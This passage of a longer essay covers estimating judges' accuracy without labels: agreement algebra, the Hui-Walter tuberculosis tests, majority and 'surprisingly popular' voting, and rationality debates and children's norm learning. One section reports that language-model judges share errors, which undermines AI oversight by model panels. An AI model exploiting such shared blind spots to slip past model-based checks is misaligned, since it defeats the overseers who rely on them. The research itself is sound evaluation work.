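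The method usually assumes that errors are independent given the truth. This allows two good judges to agree often because both are right, but it requires that when one is wrong about an item, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests this may nearly hold for advisers who have not communicated, or who draw on independent sources of information.

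### Three radiologists

With three judges and yes-or-no questions, school algebra is enough. Suppose that Anna is right with probability $p$, whether or not the arm is broken, and Ben with probability $q$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

$$a = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

which rearranges to

$$2a - 1 = (2p-1)(2q-1)$$

The quantity $2p-1$ measures how far Anna is from guessing. It is 1 if she is always right, 0 if she tosses a coin and −1 if she is always wrong.

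Anna, Ben and a third radiologist, Clara, read 1,000 X-rays. Anna and Ben agree on 74% of them, Anna and Clara on 66%, and Ben and Clara on 62%. Writing $x$, $y$ and $z$ for their distances from guessing, we get $xy = 0.48$, $xz = 0.32$ and $yz = 0.24$. Therefore

$$x^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

If $x$ is 0.8, then $y$ is 0.6 and $z$ is 0.4, and the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. So we have worked out, without examining any arms, that Anna has misread about 100 of the X-rays, Ben about 200 and Clara about 300.

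But $x$ could also be −0.8. The accuracies are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the arms that seemed broken on the first solution are sound. Both solutions fit the agreement rates exactly, and more X-rays would not help us choose between them. We can choose the first only by assuming that the radiologists beat chance. We need to assume this of only one of them, because the three products are positive, which means the radiologists are either all better than chance or all worse. The assumption is very safe for radiologists, but it comes from what we know about medical training. It plays the same role as the assumption that an agent tends to choose what it prefers, which failed for the smoker who wanted to give up.

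The calculation also assumed that each radiologist is as good at recognising a sound arm as a broken one. Suppose instead that half the arms are broken, and that all three radiologists recognise every sound arm but miss half of the fractures. Each is right 75% of the time. Any two of them agree on all the sound arms and half the broken ones, so they also agree 75% of the time. From that agreement rate, the formula estimates each radiologist's accuracy at about 85%. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory* makes the same assumption, but reports that its estimates seem robust to rater bias in 1,200 simulated data sets, which is encouraging for cases where the bias is milder than in this example.

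The formula fails here partly because agreement rates leave out some of the data. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for this. Three judges can produce eight patterns of yes and no, whose frequencies add up to 1, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of arms that are broken. If the judges' errors are independent given the truth, the frequencies of the full patterns can therefore give estimates that agreement rates cannot.

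### Two tests for tuberculosis

Two judges usually aren't enough to estimate their error rates, because their judgments provide three independent numbers for five unknowns. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying two tests to two populations with different rates of a disease. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are six independent numbers for six unknowns.

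Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data came from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. This calculation also has a mirror-image solution, in which 97.3% of the people in the school district and 28.3% of those at the sanatorium had tuberculosis, and both tests were nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter rule out this solution by assuming that the standard test has practical value.

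They then checked their results against 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory had confirmed by growing the bacteria. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, very close to the estimates. The check matters because the method assumes that the tests err independently, and these two tests do not clearly meet that assumption. Hui and Walter say it is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs looked for a reaction in the skin of the arm. Both might have missed a patient whose skin reacted weakly. The laboratory cultures suggest that this did not distort the estimates much, but Hui and Walter could not have learned that from the skin tests alone.

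### Mistakes that all the judges make

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara read another 1,000 X-rays. Of these, 200 are misleading, and all three get all 200 wrong. They perform as before on the other 800, so Anna reads 720 of the 1,000 correctly, Ben 640 and Clara 560.

Their agreement rates have nevertheless gone up. Anna and Ben agree on all 200 misleading X-rays and on 74% of the other 800, which makes 79.2% overall. The rates for the other two pairs are 72.8% and 69.6%. The same algebra as before gives

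$$x^2 = \frac{0.584 \times 0.456}{0.392} \approx 0.679$$

so Anna's estimated accuracy is 91%, slightly higher than in the first batch, although she has made almost three times as many errors.

The agreement rates would have been exactly the same if the 200 X-rays had been so easy that all three radiologists got them right. In that case the estimates would have been nearly correct:

| | Accuracy if all three misread the 200 | Accuracy if all three read the 200 correctly | Estimate from agreement |
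|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 72% | 92% | 91% |
| Ben | 64% | 84% | 85% |
| Clara | 56% | 76% | 78% |

Disagreement between judges cannot show whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that vote entropy, a measure of how evenly a panel divides, is zero in both cases.

More judges can sometimes reveal that an assumption has failed. Four judges have six pairwise agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so the equations relating them may contradict each other. But if the four judges are equally good and share a blind spot, all six rates will be equal and the equations will be consistent despite the failed assumption.

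If we drop the independence assumption and put nothing in its place, we can't learn even how many arms are broken. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for panels of language models. Let $\theta$ be the true share of yes items, and let $f_1(r)$ and $f_0(r)$ be the probabilities of a pattern of votes $r$ when the true answer is yes and when it is no. The observed frequency of the pattern is

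$$\pi(r) = (1-\theta)f_0(r) + \theta f_1(r)$$

Suppose that the votes have nothing to do with the truth, so that $f_0$ and $f_1$ both equal $\pi$. The equation then holds for every $\theta$ from 0 to 1. Assuming that true yes items get at least as many yes votes as the others doesn't narrow this range, because it allows them to be equal.

Chen and her colleagues recover some information by assuming minimum accuracies established elsewhere. For example, if a panel calls 40% of arms broken, and trusted cases show that it correctly identifies at least 80% of broken arms and at least 80% of sound ones, then the true share of broken arms is between 25% and 50%. This range is useful, but it depends on a small set of cases whose correct answers are already known. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) similarly concludes that a correction for a model's bias based on its comparisons alone is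 assumed rather than estimated, and recommends using trusted examples or a specially paired design.

### Majority vote

Many people skip the estimation and accept the majority's answer. This is the best way to guess the truth when the judges are independent, equally accurate and better than chance. But one can also define the correct answer as the majority's, which amounts to a latent-class model whose hidden variable is set by definition. The majority then cannot be wrong, and a judge's error rate is the share of cases in which she disagrees with the majority.

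In the first batch of X-rays, all three radiologists agree on 510. Anna is outvoted on 110, Ben on 150 and Clara on 230. If the majority answer is treated as correct, they score 89%, 85% and 77%, which is one point below Anna's true accuracy and above Ben's and Clara's. If the independence assumption holds, Anna is right in 54 of the 110 cases where she is outvoted. The majority is right about 902 X-rays, only two more than Anna gets right by herself.

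All of this is consistent with treating the majority only as evidence. But anyone who defines truth as agreement must count those 54 correct readings as Anna's mistakes and say that nobody misread the 200 X-rays that all three got wrong.

### When the minority is right

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, describe a way to overrule the majority without knowing who the experts are. They ask people to answer a question and to predict how others will answer it. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

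One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, presumably because it is a large and famous city in the state. The minority probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expected to be outvoted. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them. On average, therefore, people predicted more yes votes than there were, so the surprisingly popular answer was no.

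Prelec and his colleagues use an idealised example to explain why this should work. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know both percentages but not which one applies, so they predict a figure between the two. The actual figure is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so Philadelphia is not the capital. A majority vote would answer yes in either case. The example requires that an answer get more votes when it is true than when it is false, which is weaker than requiring most voters to be right.

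On 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that votes would split nearly evenly. A majority can be too cautious, as it was with the art prices. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time, because expensive works are rare and every voter allowed for this separately.

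The method needs people's predictions of how others will vote, as well as their own votes. Prelec and his colleagues prove that two questions with opposite answers can produce identical votes and confidence levels. Predictions help distinguish such questions because they reflect what people know about how others would vote if the correct answer were different. The proof guarantees only that the method selects the best answer given the available evidence, so the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong if all of that evidence is misleading.

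### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers can easily ask dozens of language models the same questions, and they often use models to judge other models' answers. But many models learn from similar text, so the assumption that their errors are independent is doubtful.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results: Hugging Face's, with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where random choice would give about 13%, and 60% of the time on Helm, where it would give 33%. Some agreement above chance is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but tempting options distort estimates of accuracy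 based on agreement just as shared training data does. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the analysis allowed for shared developers and, where known, architecture and size.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

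Studies from 2026 express the problem as a number of independent judges. If $n$ judges have errors that correlate at $\bar\rho$ on average, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave five small open-weight models two kinds of prompt each and treated them as ten judges. Each had to choose the better of two responses. Their errors correlated at 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth about 1.4. The formula measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority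 will be. But the strong models' majority was right 93.3% of the time, so voting added very little.

Other panels give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judges labelling products for online shops were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, with errors correlating at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models' rough estimates of quantities. Their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme items, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison is weaker because the human figures come from earlier work, and any forecasters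 will miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

The cause of shared errors is also easy to misread. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they might if the questions required the same knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest such pattern apart from overall skill came from a preference for certain answer letters and depended on one small model.

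Disagreement can still help identify errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) propose flagging an answer as doubtful when a second model assigns the answer's words a low probability. They present this as a practical way to catch errors without labels. The method will miss a wrong answer if the second model also assigns it a high probability.

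Better statistical methods do not remove the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid and Skene's method and other established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

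### What the hidden variable stands for

In Kohli's experiment, a model is "wrong" when it disagrees with the majority of 100 human annotators. In about half of the unanimous errors, the models answered "contradiction" and most of the annotators did not. The votes don't show whether the models all misread these sentences or correctly applied a stricter idea of contradiction than the annotators did.

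A latent-class model cannot show whether there is a fact for the judges to be right or wrong about, because it assumes that every item has one true answer. It finds the hidden division of the items that best explains how often the judges agree. Suppose that three friends say whether they think each of 1,000 films is good. The first and second agree on 74% of the films, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The model estimates their accuracies at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, whether or not there is any fact about which films are good. The friends might all be favouring short films, in which case the 0.9 would measure how consistently the first friend does so.

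The same thing can happen where there are real norms. At the red light, three residents who judged by local custom would find 2 breaches, and three traffic officers who judged by the law would find 30. The members of each panel may agree almost perfectly, and so receive high estimated accuracies, but the hidden variable represents a different norm for each panel.

A poor fit can suggest that the judges fall into two camps, which may be using different standards, but a good fit shows only that the judges have something in common. The same limit applies to surprisingly popular voting. Prelec and his colleagues tested it on state capitals and market prices, which they could look up, but they also recommend it for questions of artistic merit and for historical conjectures that nobody can verify. The method will produce an answer to such a question even if the question has no correct one.

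Hui and Walter had good reason to assume that each person either had tuberculosis or did not, because bacteriologists had identified the bacillus that causes it. They could not have learned this from the counts of positive and negative skin tests.

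## Experiments on human reasoning and the dispute over who is mistaken

Hui and Walter could check their skin tests against bacteria grown in a laboratory, but psychologists who study reasoning have no comparable check, so they usually mark people's answers by the rules of logic or probability theory. By those rules, most people get some short, apparently simple problems wrong. Some philosophers and psychologists have replied that when nearly everyone gives the same answer, the marking is more likely to be mistaken than the answer.

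### Four cards

The English psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in the 1960s. In the original version, which *Psychology Classics* (2012) reproduces, every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant sees an A, a consonant, a 4 and a 7. The experimenter proposes the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

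The standard here is propositional logic, in which "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So only a card with a vowel and an odd number would refute the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so those are the cards to turn. The 4 can't refute the rule, whatever is on its back. About 4% of participants choose the A and the 7. About 45% choose the A and the 4, 35% the A alone, and 7% the A, the 4 and the 7.

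A participant who took "one side" to mean the side facing up would be right to turn only the A. But *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a version without this ambiguity. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird covered half of each card and asked whether, for these four cards, a circle on the left meant a circle on the right. People found this just as hard. In one group of 128 university students, only 5 solved the problem. Reading the rule as "a vowel if and only if an even number" wouldn't make the A and the 4 correct either, because any of the four cards could then refute it, so the participant would have to turn them all.

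People do much better with some familiar rules. When the rule was that a sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. Someone checking the post would naturally look for sealed envelopes with too little postage, which break the rule. So people can search for counterexamples, even if they don't with letters and numbers.

Wason and Johnson-Laird also asked some participants who had wanted to see only one card to uncover a second, which showed that the rule was false. Many agreed that the second card showed this but still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it.

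### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 undergraduates about a fictitious woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% thought the second more probable.

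If $T$ stands for "Linda is a bank teller" and $F$ for "Linda is active in the feminist movement", this answer violates the conjunction rule of probability theory:

$$P(T \text{ and } F) \le P(T)$$

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women like Linda work as bank tellers, at most 5 in 100 can be feminist bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that probability theory doesn't give the correct probability that Linda is a bank teller. People who know different things can reasonably give different figures, and the theory only restricts how the figures relate to each other. The economists' tests of consistency are similar in this respect, but here it is clear which answer is wrong, because a student who calls the feminist bank teller more probable than the bank teller is mistaken whatever figures she has in mind.

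The obvious defence of the students is that they took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 other students to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, a format that gives them less reason to read the statements as mutually exclusive. Of these students, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. In another version, the simpler statement described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, and the figure fell to 57% of 75 students. Misreading probably explains some of the original 85%, but by no means all.

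Other critics have suggested that people use the word "probable" more loosely than mathematicians do. But when the researchers avoided the word and asked 60 students which statement they would choose for a $10 bet, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, although the other bet would also have won whenever that one did. Training helped more, as only 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating.

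Doctors made the same mistake in their own field. One question concerned a woman with blood clots in the lung, a condition that often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked an unlikely symptom as less probable than the same symptom together with a typical one. Of the 62 who answered a question about how they had read the problem, 60 had understood that the patient might have other symptoms as well. When the researchers confronted another 24 physicians with their answers, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

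### Competence and performance

In a much-discussed 1981 paper, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could not show people to be irrational. He would have expected the physicians' dismay.

As Stich explains it, Cohen's argument starts from how people justify norms of reasoning. The evidence for a norm must come from intuitions, which Cohen describes as immediate and untutored inclinations to judge, for example, that one statement follows from another. A logician looks for the simplest set of principles that agrees with most of these judgments, and can tolerate scattered exceptions, just as physicists tolerate gases that don't quite obey the ideal gas law. A psychologist who wants to describe ordinary people's ability to reason must start from the same intuitions and simplify them in the same way, so she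 will arrive at the same principles. If people's ability were different, their intuitions would be different too, and the logician would have to revise the norm.

Cohen calls this ability competence. It lets people judge intuitively what follows from what, or what is more probable, and it operates uniformly under ideal conditions and often under others. Performance is what people do on a particular occasion, when they may be inattentive or unable to remember everything they need. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A tired speaker who says "the boxes is heavy" may still know English grammar. Cohen accepts that people often reason badly, but holds that all their errors are errors of performance, so an experiment can show how people slip but not that their competence is defective.

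So people can violate Cohen's norm, because it is set by their competence and not by everything they do. But he leaves no possibility that the competence itself is wrong. His account therefore faces the difficulty about ideal conditions raised by the case of Smith, who forgets to carry even when rested and attentive.

Cohen's premise about evidence is also not enough to establish his conclusion. He explicitly leaves open what logic and probability theory are about, and says only that their evidence comes from intuitions. But evidence can mislead, so if intuitions were only evidence of what is probable, most people's intuitions about some kind of case could be wrong, and someone might discover this by counting how often things happen.

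The experiments fit his distinction only in part. The physicians behaved like people who had slipped. But Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students an argument for each answer about Linda. The first was that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the second was that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. 65% of the students found the second more convincing. One participant who accepted the conjunction rule in a later interview explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

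The selection task raises the question of which judgments Cohen should count. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports an analysis of 228 experiments that supports a two-stage theory in which intuition leads people to choose cards that match the rule, and only deliberation leads them to look for counterexamples. If that is right, immediate and untutored inclinations favour the wrong cards. Cohen could count the more reflective judgments instead, but then he has to assume that reflection leads people to the right answer.

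### Fallacies that survive reflection

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman held that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting each to fit the other. We drop a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to give up. When everything fits, the result is what the philosopher John Rawls later called a reflective equilibrium. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett (1980) argued against Goodman that rules and inferences are sometimes unjustified even when they fit together in this way.

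A bad rule can also fit people's practice. In craps, the chance of throwing a seven with two dice is one in six on every throw, but many gamblers believe that it rises each time a seven fails to come up. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich (1988) thinks that many of them would still accept this principle after hearing it stated and comparing it with their own practice. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed versions of it. If reflective equilibrium is what makes an inference justified, then these gamblers' inference is justified.

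Stich's target is the constitutive claim that being justified is the same thing as being in reflective equilibrium. The gamblers don't refute the weaker claim that reflective equilibrium is good evidence that a rule is justified, since good evidence can sometimes mislead. Stich admits that whether any particular fallacy would survive reflection is an empirical question, and part of his evidence is anecdotal, but his argument needs only the possibility. If people could reflect carefully and still accept the gambler's fallacy, and would still be wrong, then justification is something other than their acceptance of the rule.

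Stich objects to Cohen's view because he sees no reason to assume that everyone has the same competence in reasoning. Linguistic competence varies, so a linguist describes a French speaker's competence and a Korean speaker's separately and doesn't ask which is correct. If competence in reasoning also varies, Cohen's method produces several norms and gives no way to choose between them. Treating each person's norm as right for that person would make a stupid inference acceptable whenever it came naturally. Choosing the majority's norm is no better, because most people seem to ignore regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Stich concludes that most people therefore infer badly.

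Stich and Nisbett proposed that the standard is instead the reflective equilibrium of experts. This fits what people do, since someone baffled by regression to the mean will usually defer to a statistician. It also explains how psychologists can find widespread error without contradiction, because they judge lay people by expert standards. But experts of the time wrote the nineteenth-century logic books that endorsed the gambler's fallacy. On this proposal, the fallacy was justified for as long as experts accepted it, and the statisticians who rejected it were changing the standard rather than correcting a mistake. Stich had turned against the whole approach by 1988.

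Natural selection favours what helps an animal to reproduce, and that can include a habit of making mistakes. Stich makes this point against the argument that evolution provides a standard of reasoning that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. According to that argument, true beliefs help animals survive, so natural selection should have given us ways of reasoning that usually lead to true beliefs. Stich cites experiments in which John Garcia gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that flavour afterwards, and later work found the same effect when the radiation came up to 12 hours after the meal. Stich suspects, though he has no figures, that most illness in wild rats does not come from unusual food either. If he is right, the rats' strategy is wrong more often than right. It could still benefit them, because skipping a harmless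 meal does a rat much less harm than eating a poisonous one.

### Who gives the textbook answer

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for evidence about the norm in differences between individuals. They gave students a range of reasoning problems and compared their answers with their scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. Students who chose the logically correct cards in the selection task, or who avoided the conjunction fallacy, tended to have higher SAT scores. Students who did well on one problem also tended to do well on others.

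This is a difficulty for Cohen, because if wrong answers were only random lapses of attention, we would have little reason to expect the same people to make them on one problem after another. He could reply that differences in memory or concentration would also produce this pattern, but that explanation fits badly with problems as short as the Linda problem.

Stanovich and West also argued that we have reason to think an answer is correct if people with more cognitive ability or a better understanding of the problem tend to give it. The method does not always support the textbook answer, since they found no such tendency towards it on some problems about base rates (how common something is in the population). The tendency is reasonable evidence, because we often trust the judgment of people who have thought harder. But examiners also have to decide which SAT answers are right, and they learned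 the same mathematics as the psychologists. Schools that taught the gambler's fallacy might find that their best pupils accepted it most firmly. The correlation supports the norm only if we already have some reason to think that the test measures good reasoning.

### The same cards without a mistake

In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people who choose the A and the 4 have made no mistake, because they are answering a different question. On this view, people choose cards to learn as much as they can about whether letters and numbers are connected at all, rather than to refute the rule.

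A simplified version of the calculation shows why the 4 might then be a good choice. Suppose that vowels and even numbers are both rare, so that 10% of a large stock of cards have a vowel and 20% have an even number. Before turning any card, a participant thinks it equally likely that the rule holds and that letters and numbers are unrelated. Let $a$ be the chance of a certain result if the rule holds and $b$ its chance if they are unrelated. The information that she can expect from turning the card, in bits, is

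$$I = H\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) - \frac{H(a)+H(b)}{2}$$

where $H(x) = -x\log_2 x - (1-x)\log_2(1-x)$ measures uncertainty. The four cards then compare as follows:

| Card | Result | Chance if the rule holds | Chance if unrelated | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | even number | 100% | 20% | 0.61 |
| 4 | vowel | 50% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 7 | vowel | 0% | 10% | 0.05 |
| consonant | even number | 11% | 20% | 0.01 |

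The A is the most informative card, followed by the 4. The A is also the card people choose most often, again followed by the 4. Turning over the 7 could refute the rule, but few cards have vowels, so it will probably reveal nothing useful.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine whether this account or Wason's is correct, because people could make the same selections if they were trying to test the rule and doing it badly, or if they were trying to gain information and doing it efficiently. Similarly, a flawed planner or a different reward can explain the same behaviour.

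The instructions do help, however, because Wason and Johnson-Laird's question about circles concerned only the four cards on the table, and the card with a circle on the right can't settle it. The assumption of rarity is also false of ordinary letters and numbers. About 20% of the letters in the alphabet are vowels, and half of all whole numbers are even. With those figures, the expected information is 0.03 bits for the 4 and 0.11 for the 7, so even a person who wanted information should prefer the 7. Oaksford and Chater hold that people bring the assumption from everyday life, where the things that rules mention are usually rare. That may well be true, but it looks more like an explanation of why people make a mistake with these cards than a reason to deny that they make one.

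The calculation also scores each card separately. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, compared real experiments with 10,000 simulated ones in which people chose each card just as often but independently of the others. The real choices were reliably more patterned than the simulated ones. This counts against any theory that people decide about each card separately, but not against the idea that they are looking for information.

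### Leaving out the verdict

In 2011, the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans objected to the way both sides of this dispute used their data. When several formal systems could each serve as the norm for a problem, researchers had been tempted to treat what people do, or what clever people do, as what people ought to do. Elqayam and Evans thought this inferred an "ought" from an "is". They recommended that psychologists use logic and probability theory to describe how people think, and stop using them to judge whether people's answers are correct.

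Much of the research would still be sound despite this. Tversky and Kahneman explain the answers about Linda by representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a stereotype. They had asked another 88 students to rank the statements about Linda by how much she resembles the typical member of each group, without mentioning probability. The average ranks for resemblance and for probability correlated at 0.98. We can accept this as a discovery about how people think without saying that they think badly. But a patient may still want to know whether her doctor has overestimated a risk, and she can't learn that from a description of how he arrived at his estimate.

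### Rationality as a social norm

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues accept that there are norms of reasoning but hold that communities create them. They compare a person to a large language model that has learned from its culture. On their theory, people act by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" An earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), defines norms as patterns of behaviour that result from conventional patterns of approval and disapproval.

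Leibo and colleagues apply this to reasoning. They hold that to be rational is to think and act in line with a community's epistemic norms, which define what it regards as a valid argument or credible evidence. One such norm is to list the options, estimate their consequences and choose the one with the highest expected value. Economists maintain this norm by rejecting papers that violate the axioms of expected utility, and a manager who decides without a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble at work.

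The Hadza, a people of Tanzania, make bows good enough to provide most of their meat. Yet researchers found that expert bow makers did not know about some of the design trade-offs, and that most explained their choices by saying that this was the Hadza way or that the elders had taught it. On the theory, these bow makers are following their own community's norm rather than failing to follow an economist's.

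This is a plausible account of how people acquire standards of reasoning and why those standards vary between professions. The theory also avoids Cohen's difficulty about individuals, because a person's reasoning can violate the community's norms however natural it feels. But if the community's approval is what makes reasoning rational, then the gambler's fallacy is rational in a casino where everyone disapproves of people who reject it. Stich's objection to reflective equilibrium applies here with little change.

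Leibo and colleagues could answer that their theory describes what communities call rational, but their own examples rely on more than description. One concerns partisans who see figures from an imaginary study of gun control. The raw numbers suggest one conclusion, and the ratios support the opposite. Some people work out the ratios, dislike the result, and talk themselves out of it. They say that political loyalty can make people bad at mathematics and lead to worse decisions. Yet these people are following the norms of their political group, which may well reward them for it. To call their decisions worse, one has to prefer the norm of calculating ratios, and the theory gives no reason to prefer it except that some other community enforces it.

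The other example is a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, and Leibo and colleagues suggest that this answer may come from an implicit norm for simple subtraction. They call 5 cents the correct answer and attribute it to a longer, step-by-step habit of thought. If both answers follow learned norms, which one is correct has to depend on approval. They say that some communities, above all scientific ones, let feedback from the physical world settle what is correct, but a shopkeeper gets that feedback without belonging to such a community. If the ball costs 10 cents and the bat costs $1 more, the customer owes $1.20, even in a town where everybody approves of the answer 10 cents.

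## Experiments on learning unwritten norms from conduct and sanctions

A child who grew up in a town where everybody approved of the answer 10 cents would probably learn to give it, even though nobody had written the rule down. People learn most rules of manners and conversation this way, by watching what others do and noticing what gets a bad reaction. Psychologists have studied how children do this, and computer scientists have recently given language models a similar task with invented norms. How much of a norm can a learner recover from conduct alone, and how much do sanctions add?

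### What children infer from other people's conduct

In 2008 the developmental psychologists Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported experiments in which an adult showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple game. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a control condition, the puppet performed the same action in a context where it was not a mistake. Children of both ages protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it more often when the action was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly.

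The movement was the same in both conditions, so the children were judging it by the game the puppet was supposed to be playing, not just reacting to an odd movement. Their protests were the kind of criticism that Hart thought distinguished a rule from a habit. The experiment shows that very young children can hold someone else to a norm, but because an adult had taught them the game, it doesn't show that they can work out a norm from conduct alone.

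A 2017 study by Steven Roberts and colleagues comes closer to testing that. Children aged 4 to 13 learned about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different kinds of berries. They then met a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries. The children disapproved, the younger ones more than the older ones, although they knew only what each group typically ate. Their guess was reasonable, since many habits that a whole group shares are norms. But the Hibbles might just have liked the taste of their own berries, in which case the children mistook a departure from a regularity for a breach of a norm.

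Children also copy actions that achieve nothing, a behaviour psychologists call over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* traces its discovery to an experiment by Horner and Whiten, in which three- and four-year-olds watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children repeated even the actions that visibly did nothing to release the reward, whereas chimpanzees left them out. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that later studies found over-imitation from about 14 months of age.

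Over-imitation alone doesn't show what a child has learned, even though it looks like norm learning. Suppose a girl taps a box twice because an adult did. She may think that one is supposed to tap. She may think that tapping helps to open the box, an explanation that *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* calls the causal confusion account. Or she may just want to be like the adult, as the affiliative account described in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* holds.

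Ben Kenward and colleagues argued that norm learning explains over-imitation better than causal confusion does. When they asked five-year-olds about the unnecessary action, most did not say it was necessary, though most did say this about a comparable action that was necessary. However, *Social Learning in the Real-World* found a good deal of over-imitation among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment, even without any social interaction. Its results fit the theory that people first copy everything and later drop whatever turns out to be useless.

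Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschool children copied unnecessary actions less when copying had a material cost. This is hard to explain on the causal account, because a child who thought the action opened the box would still have to perform it to get the reward. The result is compatible with both of the other accounts, since people will sometimes give up either a rule or a wish to fit in when acting on it requires a large enough sacrifice.

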